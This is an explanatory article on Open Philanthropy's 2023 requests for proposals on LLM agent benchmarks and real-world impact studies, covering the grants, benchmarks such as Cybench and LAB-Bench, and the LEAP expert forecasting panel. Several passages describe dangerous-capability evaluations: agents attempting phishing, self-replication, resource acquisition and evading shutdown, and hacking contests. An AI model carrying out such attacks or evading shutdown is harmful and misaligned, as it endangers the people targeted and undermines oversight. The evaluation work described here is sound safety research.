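# Open Philanthropy's 2023 requests for proposals on LLM agent benchmarks and real-world impacts

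## What the two requests asked for, and why

On 10 November 2023 the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy published two requests for proposals, which are open invitations to apply for research money. Both concerned what systems built from large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could do in the real world and would soon be able to do. The benchmark request was for new benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. The impacts request was for surveys, trials and forecasts of what happens when people use LLM systems. Open Philanthropy eventually paid out about $25 million through the benchmark request and $2 to 3 million through the impacts request.

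Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the main organization through which Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz donate their money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, describes it as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk. It had grown quickly by the time of the requests. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, put its staff at about 110 and its yearly giving at more than $750 million.

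Ajeya Cotra, who wrote most of both texts, had joined as a research analyst in July 2016, according to Coefficient Giving's *Ajeya Cotra* profile. For six years she wrote long research reports and made no grants. She began making them in 2022, she told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its foundation could not keep its promises to researchers. Open Philanthropy stepped in, and Cotra made some 50 grants in about six weeks. The experience left her wanting better reasons for making grants. Most of the organization's technical safety grants until then had depended on whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety, and few were based on a detailed explanation of how the research would help. In late 2023 she took over the technical safety portfolio, which had no leader, and used the benchmark request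 to try basing grants on that kind of explanation. She calls it by far the narrowest and most deeply justified technical request that Open Philanthropy had issued up to then.

### LLM agents in late 2023

Open Philanthropy defined an LLM agent as an LLM joined to a program that carries out the actions the model chooses, for instance in a web browser or on a command line. The program returns the results to the model, which then picks its next action. A chatbot can draft a short script, but an agent can also run it, read the error message, look for a fix online and try again. Similarly, a chatbot can offer advice about identity theft, while a capable agent could commit the theft itself.

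In 2023 agents mostly failed at this. *WebArena* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 812 tasks on working imitations of an online shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and similar services. An agent running on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, completed 14.41% of them, while people completed 78.24%. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents on 12 tasks related to whether an AI system could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. The researchers worked at ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. Their tasks ranged from searching a file system for a password to a targeted phishing attack. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on the harder ones, and the researchers warned that these results gave little assurance about the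 next generation of models. *Evaluating Large Language Models*, a survey from autumn 2023, described the evaluation of LLMs as agents as being in its infancy.

### The case for new benchmarks

Cotra's argument in the announcement, *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023), starts from a disagreement among experts. Some expected AI to outperform professionals at virtually all tasks within decades, while others expected a modest impact before LLMs ran into fundamental limits. The benchmark request put the first group's horizon at five to twenty years and gave examples of both views. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others urged readers in a paper to take seriously the possibility that AI would surpass people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next". OpenAI found it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. Among the skeptics, Yann LeCun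 expected the field to abandon the current type of language model within a few years, Andrew Ng put human-level AI 30 to 50 years away, and Gary Marcus thought it at least 80% likely that human-level AI would need something beyond deep learning.

Existing benchmarks could not settle this disagreement. Most, such as MMLU (exam questions across many subjects) and MATH (competition problems), pose self-contained questions, so they measure how well a chatbot answers rather than how well an agent pursues a goal. A few tested agents, but some of those used video games or text adventures, whose relevance to real work is unclear. Most of the others used simple web errands, such as finding the café nearest to a university library or canceling an order. Open Philanthropy argued that even if the next agents did all of these perfectly, it would still not be obvious how close they were to doing anything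 more consequential.

Scores on such tasks did rise. *WebOperator* (2025) lists a GPT-4 agent at 15.0% on WebArena, a 2024 GPT-4 agent at 35.5%, and a 2024 agent built on the newer GPT-4o at 53.0%. Part of that rise came from better programs around the same model, so a score is hard to read as a measure of the model alone.

The best evidence that the old benchmarks failed to measure what mattered comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and forecasters debated catastrophic risks. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 7.5% among the most concerned third of participants and 0.01% among the least concerned third. Both groups forecast about the same top scores for 2030, roughly 87% on MATH and 89% on MMLU, so the actual scores will not settle their disagreement about the danger.

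A harder test might do better. In a follow-up project, forecasters estimated the chance that ARC Evals or a similar group would find, by 2030, that leading models could devise strategies to replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The median estimate was 28.3% in the concerned group and 1% among the skeptics. The skeptics' forecasts moved toward concern when they supposed that an evaluator had made such a finding. Open Philanthropy rightly called this evidence preliminary, because it rests on one question and on how skeptics expected to react to a result that nobody had yet produced.

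This uncertainty mattered for policy. If agents were about to outperform people across the board, very strict controls could be warranted, up to a worldwide ban on developing the most advanced LLMs. If the fears were unfounded, such controls would be a huge overreach, and if the truth lay in between, the right precautions would depend on the details. *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, the slides for a webinar that Open Philanthropy held for applicants that November, added a more immediate reason: much regulation, and much self-regulation by companies, already relied on evaluations of what models can do. In pre-deployment testing, for example, evaluators check a model's abilities and risks before its public release, and how much they learn depends on the tasks they use.

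Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks that would help predict very large effects, and it listed three. Agents might replace or outperform people in professions that make up a large share of the labor market. They might steal or destroy billions of dollars in value, kill thousands of people or spread destructive technologies, whether at someone's direction or on their own initiative. Or they might hugely speed up research and development, especially on AI itself, by automating the steps that had held it back.

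The drawback was acceleration risk, the risk that measuring AI abilities speeds up the development of dangerous AI, for example by showing investors what is possible or giving developers a target. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* acknowledged that sharing such information might draw more investment into the field, but argued that sharing it still reduces risk significantly. Open Philanthropy reached a similar judgment after Cotra surveyed people who work on AI risk.

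### Three priorities

Open Philanthropy wanted benchmarks on which a high score would make skeptics more open to the idea that agents could soon automate important professions, and a low score would calm people who fear an imminent catastrophe. It derived three priorities from this aim and called them the "three Cs".

Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how closely a test score tracks the real ability it is meant to measure. A life satisfaction questionnaire has poor construct validity if unhappy people tick "satisfied" because they want to look content. Chess has the same problem as a test of AI. There is no obvious connection between a given level of play and a given effect on the economy, so skeptics and enthusiasts will draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Open Philanthropy therefore preferred tasks from real professions, in settings as realistic as cost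 and safety allow. It did not rule out games but held them to a higher standard.

The hardest tasks also had to be consequential. Open Philanthropy's example was a proposal by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, to test whether an AI system could make a million dollars, an ability few people would dismiss as unimportant. The requirement itself was less demanding. A benchmark needed at least one task that would take a typical expert in a fairly common, well-paid profession a few hours or more. Anthropic's safety policy had used a similar threshold of two to eight hours. Open Philanthropy reserved the right to fund some easier benchmarks if it received too few strong proposals.

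That target was soon outdated. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the successor request of early 2025, called for tasks that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more. By then, some relevant benchmarks were at or near saturation, the point where the best systems score too close to the maximum for a benchmark to distinguish between them.

The third priority was a continuous scale, on which scores rise gradually as agents improve. A benchmark where scores stay near zero for years and then jump gives no warning. The best scores on MATH, for example, rose from about 5% in 2021 to over 50% in mid-2022, years earlier than professional forecasters had predicted. Open Philanthropy said it was unsure how to prevent such jumps, but it suggested some ideas, including partial credit. In the phishing task that Kinniment and colleagues set, a GPT-4 agent researched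 its target and wrote a reasonable email, then built a fake web page that would not have convinced anyone. Their rubric had only one grade between complete and incomplete. A finer rubric could credit each subtask or count how often a person had to step in. But points for subtasks may not show how close an agent is to completing the whole task, because the last missing step may be the hard one.

### Sacrifices and exclusions

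Open Philanthropy was willing to give up much of the convenience of a typical benchmark to get these properties. A single task could take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to run. Human graders could replace automatic scoring. Tasks could involve other people or the live internet, even though two runs of the same agent might then end differently. A benchmark could also have as few as ten or twenty tasks, compared with 812 in WebArena.

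In one example task, an agent has to get a meal made for four people, one of them vegetarian, on a fixed budget and within two hours, by ordering the ingredients online and hiring and instructing a human cook. Such a task would probably be out of place in a standard machine-learning benchmark. This approach has drawbacks. With only ten tasks, one lucky run moves the score by ten percentage points, and graders can disagree for a long time about whether a fake login page would fool its victim. Open Philanthropy saw a "fundamental tension" between the three Cs and conveniences such as many tasks and easy grading, and chose the three Cs.

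On other points the rules were strict. Every project had to produce a set of tasks in which an agent acts on some outside environment, along with results for at least one baseline agent. Several kinds of work were out:

- better designs for agents, unless they came about incidentally while a team set up its baseline;
- question-answering tests of an LLM on its own, in the style of MMLU;
- tests of whether an agent refuses harmful requests under a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards;
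- tests of a model's values, ethics or fairness;
- tools for good causes, such as aids for doctors or translation into minority languages.

Open Philanthropy excluded jailbreak tests because it wanted to know how competently agents perform a task when they do not refuse it. Its webinar slides listed such tests as out of scope in November 2023, and it added the exclusion to the request itself in an April 2024 clarification.

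Anyone could apply, including academics, nonprofits and independent researchers. Companies could receive grants restricted to a particular project. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $0.3 million to $3 million per project over six months to two years, including the cost of running the models. From April 2024, an initial submission needed no more than 300 words. The request closed to new submissions on 26 July 2024.

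### The conflict of interest

ARC Evals, the team whose work came closest to what Cotra wanted, was ineligible for funding when the requests were launched. This was because Cotra is married to Paul Christiano, who then ran its parent organization, the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was still among the outsiders who commented on a draft of the benchmark request. Open Philanthropy also used the ARC Evals tasks as an example and later pointed applicants to METR's software and its common format for writing tasks.

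It is unclear whether the bar was ever lifted. By July 2024, a footnote in the benchmark request disclosed the marriage and stated that Christiano was no longer employed by ARC or METR, but it did not state whether METR could now apply. Christiano had also advised METR and served on its board, and METR's *Paul Christiano* page now lists him as no longer affiliated. METR's current list of funders includes neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving, though it ends with "many others". The same page lists Cotra among METR's technical staff.

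### The impacts request

According to the webinar slides, Open Philanthropy put agents first because most accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe involve systems that pursue goals on their own, and because evaluators had especially neglected that ability. But a benchmark cannot show what people do with LLMs at work, or whether it helps them. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* on real-world impacts covered any other work that might help people understand how LLMs will affect the world over the next few years, and suggested eight kinds of project.

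First on the request's list were randomized controlled trials, which assign people by chance to use or not use a tool and compare the results. The request cited two. In one, from 2022, programmers with GitHub's coding assistant Copilot took about one hour instead of two to write a simple web server. In the other, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues at Harvard Business School found that consultants with GPT-4 did many tasks faster and better than a control group, but did some tasks worse. The mixed result is a good argument for running more trials, since a favorable result on one task is weak evidence of a tool's effect on a whole job.

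Open Philanthropy also suggested three ways to gather experience from the field: polls of the public with proper random sampling, which it had not yet seen anyone do rigorously; long interviews with people who deploy agents in companies; and collections of thousands of real cases, scraped from forums or donated by users. These collections could show patterns in where models succeed and fail, though they would not be representative samples. Another project could track key indicators in one place, from the revenue of LLM products to chip production and real interest rates, which might move if investors expected AI to change the economy. Open Philanthropy also suggested games in which players test their guesses about what an LLM can do, regularly updated overviews of all the evidence, and expert forecasts.

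The real-world impacts request was much broader than the benchmark request and gave much less guidance, with no equivalent of the three Cs. Open Philanthropy expected these proposals to vary more in how well they served its aims. It warned that it was more likely to reject them and might take longer to investigate those it did fund. It asked anyone whose idea suited the benchmark request to apply there instead.

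Conditional forecasts connect the two requests. Open Philanthropy was especially interested in these forecasts, in which experts estimate what will happen in the world if agents reach a certain score on a certain benchmark. A legislator can learn very little from a 60% score on a set of hard office tasks alone, but can learn more if both skeptics and people worried about agents have written down beforehand what they would take that score to mean for jobs or safety.

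## The benchmarks funded by the first request

When Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark request in July 2024, it put the total at $25 million. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, attribute at least eighteen grants to the request. These add up to $18.8 million, so the table below is missing about $6 million. The largest grant, according to Good Ventures' *FutureHouse — Benchmarks for Biology Research and Development*, was $2,946,250 over two years to FutureHouse, a nonprofit that wants to build AI systems that can do scientific research.

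| Field | Recipient | Amount | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Stanford University (Percy Liang) | $2,937,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Cybersecurity | New York University | $2,077,350 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Cybersecurity | University of Maryland (Yizheng Chen) | $1,721,079 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | January 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
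| Cybersecurity | Straumli | $400,000 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Cybersecurity | Daniel Kang | $265,000 | April 2025 | Good Ventures |
| Biology | FutureHouse | $2,946,250 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
| AI research | Algorithmic Research Group | $1,052,500 | August 2024 | Good Ventures |
| AI research | Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
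| AI research | Boston University | $756,396 | not given | Good Ventures |
| AI research | Matthew Kenney | $397,350 | probably September 2023 | Open Philanthropy |
| Other science | Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Other science | University of Oxford (Jakob Foerster) | $622,167 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Software, office and data work | Princeton University (Karthik Narasimhan) | $1,045,620 | May 2024 | Good Ventures |
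| Software, office and data work | Carnegie Mellon University (Graham Neubig) | $547,452 | March 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Software, office and data work | Cambridge in America | $517,693 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Forecasting | Forecasting Research Institute | $100,000 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Making money | Harmony Intelligence | $54,270 | June 2024 | Good Ventures |

Benchmarks of hacking received $8.2 million of this, and benchmarks of research in biology, AI and other sciences received $8.3 million. Benchmarks of software, office and data work received only $2.1 million, although Open Philanthropy had put replacing people in large professions first on its list of effects to predict. The smallest grant paid for a test of whether agents can make money on their own, similar to the test Suleyman had proposed.

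Three of the grant dates fall outside the period when the request was open. Kenney's grant apparently came two months before the launch. Good Ventures' page for the Algorithmic Research Group, whose project has the same stated purpose as Kenney's, mentions support from September 2023. The group's own grant came a few weeks after the request closed, perhaps only because of paperwork. Kang's second grant came nine months after Open Philanthropy announced the $25 million, so it is probably not part of that total.

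### Hacking contests

The best-known product of the cybersecurity grants is Cybench, which a Stanford team including Liang released in August 2024. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses 40 tasks from four recent "capture the flag" competitions for professionals, in which teams look for weaknesses in deliberately flawed software and exploit them to retrieve a secret string, the flag. The tasks cover six areas, including cryptography, web security and forensics.

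The agents typed commands in a Linux environment. An automatic checker gave one point for the correct flag and none otherwise. The human comparison was the fastest team's time in the original contest, which ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Hundreds or thousands of teams had entered each contest, so a typical professional would probably need longer.

In the first results, the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved only seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). GPT-4o solved five, Claude 3 Opus and OpenAI's o1-preview each solved four, and the weakest of the eight models solved two. The time humans needed for a task was a good predictor of how hard it was for agents. Without help, no agent solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, though most attempts at the shorter tasks succeeded.

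Zhang and colleagues also tried to give the test the continuous scale that Open Philanthropy wanted. They divided each task into questions that lead toward the flag and counted how many an agent answered correctly. This showed progress on tasks that no agent could finish, but also changed the ranking. The o1-preview agent had the best score on the questions, 46.8%, yet captured fewer flags than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o when agents worked without the questions as hints. With the hints, GPT-4o rose from five flags to seven, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from seven to six. With 40 tasks, differences this small may be due to chance.

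Less than two years later, Cybench was saturated. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge in every trial, according to kenhuangus, a newsletter on AI agents. Anthropic ran 35 challenges instead of the original 40, and concluded that Cybench was "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities". AI World's *Cybench, a yardstick AI outgrew* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 100%. Cybench could no longer distinguish the two models, but on CyberGym, a harder test in which agents try to reproduce vulnerabilities in real open-source software, Opus 4.6 scored 0.67 and Mythos Preview scored 0.83.

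Cybench did fairly well on the request's three priorities. Its hardest tasks easily met the requirement of a few hours of expert work, and its tasks were spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty. Its construct validity is weaker. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that some contest tasks are toy puzzles and that each task typically tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack may chain several weaknesses together. They argued that well-chosen tasks are still effective proxies, and some of theirs involve weaknesses found in actual products. Coefficient Giving later described Cybench as a test of a precursor to catastrophic hacking ability, because it does not directly test whether an agent can discover the most valuable unknown flaws.

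A later Stanford benchmark, BountyBench, is closer to real work because it uses 25 real open-source systems whose owners pay outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities, according to the Stanford AI Lab. Agents must both exploit and repair flaws. Some did about equally well at both, scoring 40% to 67.5% on exploiting and 45% to 60% on repairing. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy's grant also paid for BountyBench.

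### Biology questions

*LAB-Bench* (Rodriques 2024), which FutureHouse released in July 2024, presented 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories, meant to test the work of biology research rather than knowledge of biology. To answer them, a model must find facts in papers, their supplements, and databases, work with DNA sequences, read figures and tables, and troubleshoot laboratory protocols. FutureHouse kept a fifth of the questions private to check whether later models had trained on the public ones.

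The eighth category consists of 41 "Cloning Scenarios", multi-step problems about assembling and copying pieces of DNA. Rodriques expected each to take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. He argued that an AI would have to match people on the whole benchmark to be a useful assistant, but that this alone would not be enough. He argued that high accuracy on the Cloning Scenarios, however, was probably enough for an AI to be useful.

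FutureHouse measured accuracy over all questions and precision over the ones a model chose to answer. At first, people were far ahead of every model in almost every category, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowly beat them in precision on tables. The comparison favored people in that they could use any tool except AI chatbots, while the models had none. But this does not explain why every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance on the questions about figures, which require no tools.

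On the Cloning Scenarios, some models scored above chance by skipping hard questions and guessing on easier ones, without being able to work out the answers. Many human testers did not think the scenarios were worth their time, so the human score may be far below what trained biologists could achieve.

LAB-Bench is an odd fit for a request that excluded question-answering tests. Open Philanthropy did allow tasks that an LLM could in theory do on its own, as long as the project tested an agent on them. The first LAB-Bench results came from models without tools, so the release alone would not have met this condition. Ten-minute problems were also much shorter than the few hours Open Philanthropy wanted the hardest tasks to take. However, many of the questions call for searches or specialized software, so later researchers could use them to test agents. The grant also covered two years of work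 on several benchmarks, and LAB-Bench was only the first.

The multiple-choice questions did not stay hard for long. By early 2025, Coefficient Giving noted, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of the five categories where the two were compared. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) reported that scores in several categories were near saturation or above human level. Models had even passed the human score on the Cloning Scenarios, though the doubts about that score remain. Questions that required looking things up in databases were still difficult.

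Laurent and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Edison Scientific, built a successor, LABBench2, because the original had been simplified for the models of 2024. The original used multiple choice to make grading easier, supplied DNA sequences in the question, and showed figures on their own instead of inside a paper. LABBench2 has 1,912 tasks, and most of its literature questions require a written answer. In the hardest version of the figure questions, an agent has to find the right paper and then the right figure in it. Instead of answering the old Cloning Scenarios, an agent has to design a complete procedure, including the DNA, the enzymes and every step. A program then simulates the procedure to check whether it would work.

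These changes lowered accuracy by 26% to 46% compared with LAB-Bench, depending on the model and the type of task. Web search and the ability to run code helped considerably with finding papers, patents and clinical trials, but much less with extracting information from databases and supplementary files. The models read figures well when given them directly, worse when given the whole paper, and worst when they had to find the paper themselves. The tests included Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken, so the best scores are probably higher now.

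LABBench2 is much closer to what Open Philanthropy asked for in 2023, because it tests models with tools on tasks that resemble a researcher's work. However, it has only 14 tasks involving complete cloning designs, so its score for that kind of task is imprecise.

### Office work and research

*TheAgentCompany* (2024) is closer to the request in subject, and its full title repeats the request's almost word for word. Its acknowledgments credit a grant from Open Philanthropy, very probably the one described in Good Ventures' *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*. That grant supported a benchmark of tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do on the web. Open Philanthropy had said it preferred tasks from ordinary jobs, yet the grant was less than a fifth the size of those to Stanford for cybersecurity and to FutureHouse.

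Several teams worked on the third effect in the request, the automation of research. *ML Research Benchmark* (2024) tests agents on AI research and development. Its acknowledgments credit Open Philanthropy's funding and thank Cotra for her comments, but do not identify the grant. The Boston University project evaluates how well LLMs do academic research in machine learning. Narayanan's group at Princeton has also published CORE-Bench, and Kang's at Illinois has published CVE-Bench. Both benchmarks match the groups' grants, but Open Philanthropy does not name any resulting benchmark on its Princeton or Illinois page, so the connection is plausible but unconfirmed.

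Two projects test whether LLMs can replicate published research. Open Philanthropy funded the Oxford team to test this on papers in computational science and engineering. The Center for Open Science is working with three universities to test whether LLMs can replicate studies, judge scientific claims and eventually do research themselves (Wu, 2024, *Whether LLM agents can evaluate, replicate, and independently conduct the research process*). Replication is convenient for a benchmark because graders can compare the agent's result with a published one. But it doesn't test whether an agent can choose a question worth studying, which is a large part of a scientist's job.

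Open Philanthropy gave $880,000 to a Stanford project on this missing part, led by Tatsunori Hashimoto, to study whether LLM agents can generate ideas for machine-learning research. The grant description does not mention the benchmark request, so the table above omits the grant. In a study that matches the description, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from an LLM with ideas from human experts. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to the newsletter article *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*. Judges rated the model's ideas as slightly less feasible but more novel, and the difference in novelty was unlikely to be due to chance.

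This is a striking result for a 2024 model, but it concerns only proposals, not completed research. The model's ideas lacked variety, and LLMs were unreliable at judging the ideas they had generated. Si and colleagues also acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge. They proposed a further experiment in which researchers would carry out the ideas, to test whether the higher-rated ideas lead to better research.

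### What a score can show

A task-based test can prove that an agent can do something. If an agent retrieves a flag that only a successful attack reveals, it has carried out the attack, and skeptics do not have to trust a company's demonstration. Repeating the test with newer models shows how fast the ability is growing, until the benchmark is saturated.

Failure is weaker evidence of what a model can do than success is, because the setup may be at fault. The 2024 Cybench agent kept only the original instructions and its last three responses, with their results, in memory. When Zhang and colleagues gave the agents web search or a more flexible way to control the computer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better and GPT-4o did worse. The top score of 17.5% in August 2024 could have reassured people worried about hacking agents, but for less than two years.

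A high score can overstate how useful an agent is at work, partly because the makers of a benchmark have already done some of the job. Zhang and colleagues wrote a working solution for every Cybench task to make sure that it could be solved. A professional who examines a company's software does not know whether there is a weakness to find, and must decide when to stop looking. LAB-Bench questions specified which figure to read and listed the possible answers. LAB-Bench and LABBench2 test similar abilities and differ mainly in how realistic their tasks are, so the lower scores on LABBench2 are the best measure here of how much such help matters.

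Memorization can also raise a score. The contests behind Cybench had published their challenges with detailed solutions, which models trained later may have seen. The Stanford team limited this problem in 2024 by choosing recent contests, but those contests were years old by 2026. Memorization is unlikely to explain most of the rise, because models also improved on real software in CyberGym, but it makes a perfect score harder to interpret.

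In its 2025 request for harder tests, Coefficient Giving concluded that small steps help to tell weak agents apart, but that a high score should require an agent to work out the steps itself and connect them without supervision. Even LABBench2 meets this standard only in part. Laurent and colleagues point out that it omits physical lab work, goals that are unclear at the start, and projects that change course over days or weeks.

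An average score can also hide the step that limits what an agent can do. On the DNA tasks in LABBench2, the models were good at comparing whole sequences but poor at designing primers, the short pieces of DNA that mark where copying should begin. An experiment with the wrong primers fails however well the agent handles the other steps, so a good average is of little use to a biologist who needs the agent to do both.

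## The surveys and forecasts funded by the second request

The impacts request was much smaller. Open Philanthropy had funded $2 million in grants through it when it closed the request on 3 May 2024, according to Coefficient Giving's *Studying and Forecasting the Real-World Impacts of Systems Built from LLMs*. Cotra later told 80,000 Hours that the total was $2 to 3 million. Both figures may be right, because Open Philanthropy made at least one more grant in July 2024.

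More than half of the known funding went to a panel of experts who regularly make forecasts about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* gives the amount as $1,071,000 over two years. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier run the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Open Philanthropy thanked Ezra Karger, the corresponding author of the panel's first paper, among others, for discussions that helped shape the request.

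| Recipient | Project | Amount | Date | Listed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel | $1,071,000 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Carnegie Mellon University (Hong Shen and Fei Fang) | Database of LLM uses | $266,805 | May 2024 | Open Philanthropy |
| University of California, Santa Barbara (William Wang) | Database of LLM uses | $133,402 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
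| Forecasting Research Institute | Red-line evaluations | $125,000 | April 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Rethink Priorities (David Moss) | Surveys and interviews on LLM use | $115,887 | April 2024 | Good Ventures |
| Jennifer Lin | Report on planning by LLMs | $70,000 | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| Ali Merali | Randomized trials on model scale | $54,650 | July 2024 | Good Ventures |

These seven grants total $1.8 million. The Forecasting Research Institute also received $358,850 for work on "tripwire" evaluations, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute Tripwire Capability Evaluations*. It is unclear whether that grant came through the request. If it did, the total is about $2.2 million.

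### The smaller projects

The two universities set out to build a database and a classification of what people use LLMs for, and Rethink Priorities set out to ask various groups how they use and see LLMs at work and in daily life. A benchmark cannot provide this information, because its developers choose the tasks. But a record of use does not show whether the LLM helped, and people can misjudge how much time it saved them.

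The red-line project had three months to turn warnings about dangerous AI into tests with definite results and to forecast those results. This is close to the conditional forecasting that Open Philanthropy had said it especially wanted, since a forecast about danger is hard to check until someone specifies what counts as danger. Open Philanthropy's grant pages list no publications from this project or the one at Rethink Priorities.

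Lin's grant was for a public report on whether LLMs can do model-based planning, which means choosing actions by first predicting their likely consequences. *Can LLM-based models do model-based planning*, very probably the resulting report, concludes that systems built on LLMs could plausibly do this at scale, though inefficiently, because they might have to write out each intermediate state as text. The report also argues that existing benchmarks may measure this ability imperfectly, and proposes a new benchmark.

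### Why the request drew less interest

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the impacts request attracted much less interest than the benchmark request. She thinks this is because good measures of AI other than benchmarks are harder to devise, even though everyone agrees that benchmarks have major weaknesses. The benchmark request was also well timed, because few people were working on agents in late 2023 but many academics were keen to start.

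Her explanation is plausible, but the request itself probably contributed. Open Philanthropy gave applicants little guidance, warned them to expect more rejections, and closed the request almost three months before the first one.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 as a three-year project with monthly surveys. By the time Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), 339 experts had completed at least one survey. They included 119 specialists in AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually accurate record in earlier forecasting contests. The second survey had responses from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters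 and 1,022 members of the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

The experts who responded differed from the invited group as a whole. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, made up 14% of the invited group but 28% of respondents. Staff of leading AI labs made up 18% of the invited group but 8% of respondents. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for this, and the results barely changed. That is reassuring, although reweighting can correct only for traits the institute recorded.

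Each question comes with background information, past data where they exist, and the rule the institute will use to decide the answer. When the answer is a quantity, experts also give a range. For example, the median expert's central forecast was that people would use generative AI in 18% of American work hours in 2030, with a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9%. The median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey.

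LEAP ties some of its rewards to accuracy through proper scoring rules, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An expert who believes the probability is p but reports q has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is lowest when q equals p.

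The method is harder to apply to a question that no measurement can settle. To learn how fast experts expected AI to advance overall, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked which one the average panelist would choose in 2030. The average answers were 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress. These are not direct estimates of how likely each scenario is, because the panel could misjudge which one occurred. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of misjudging the matter either way. The expert should then answer 26%: 18% for rapid progress that the panel recognizes, plus 8% for slower progress that it mistakes for rapid. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

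### What the panel expects

The first three surveys produced these median forecasts from experts:

| Measure | Earlier level | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% | 18% |
| Share of US electricity used for AI | 1% | 7% |
| Share of adults using AI for companionship daily | 6% | 15% |
| Yearly private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $260 billion |

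These changes are large, but far smaller than those predicted by the heads of leading AI companies, some of whom expected human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The public expected less than the experts on most questions. For instance, the public's forecast was 10% of work hours, and the experts' was 18%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, and people in industry or policy.

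However, a legislator who sees only the median would miss how much experts disagree and how uncertain each one is. A quarter of experts expected drugs discovered with AI to account for more than half of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%. Across all questions where experts could give a range, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

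The background data given to experts can also influence their answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists anchoring, the tendency to answer close to a number one has just seen, among the weaknesses of expert surveys. LEAP told its experts that generative AI assisted 2% of work hours in 2024. The researchers who made that estimate later revised it to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' forecast of 18% is nine times the number they saw but only about four times the revised midpoint. They might have answered higher if they had seen the later estimate.

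Surveys published in 2026 dealt more directly with the dangers that had prompted the request. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes one on how AI might speed up AI research. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes another on cybercrime and catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the world's population.

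Summaries of the results have also caused disputes. A survey from February 2026 asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, the company that recruits superforecasters, complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the institute's blog post left out important nuance from the full report. Good Judgment has a stake in the answer, but the institute's earlier correction is a reason to check the exact question behind any LEAP headline.

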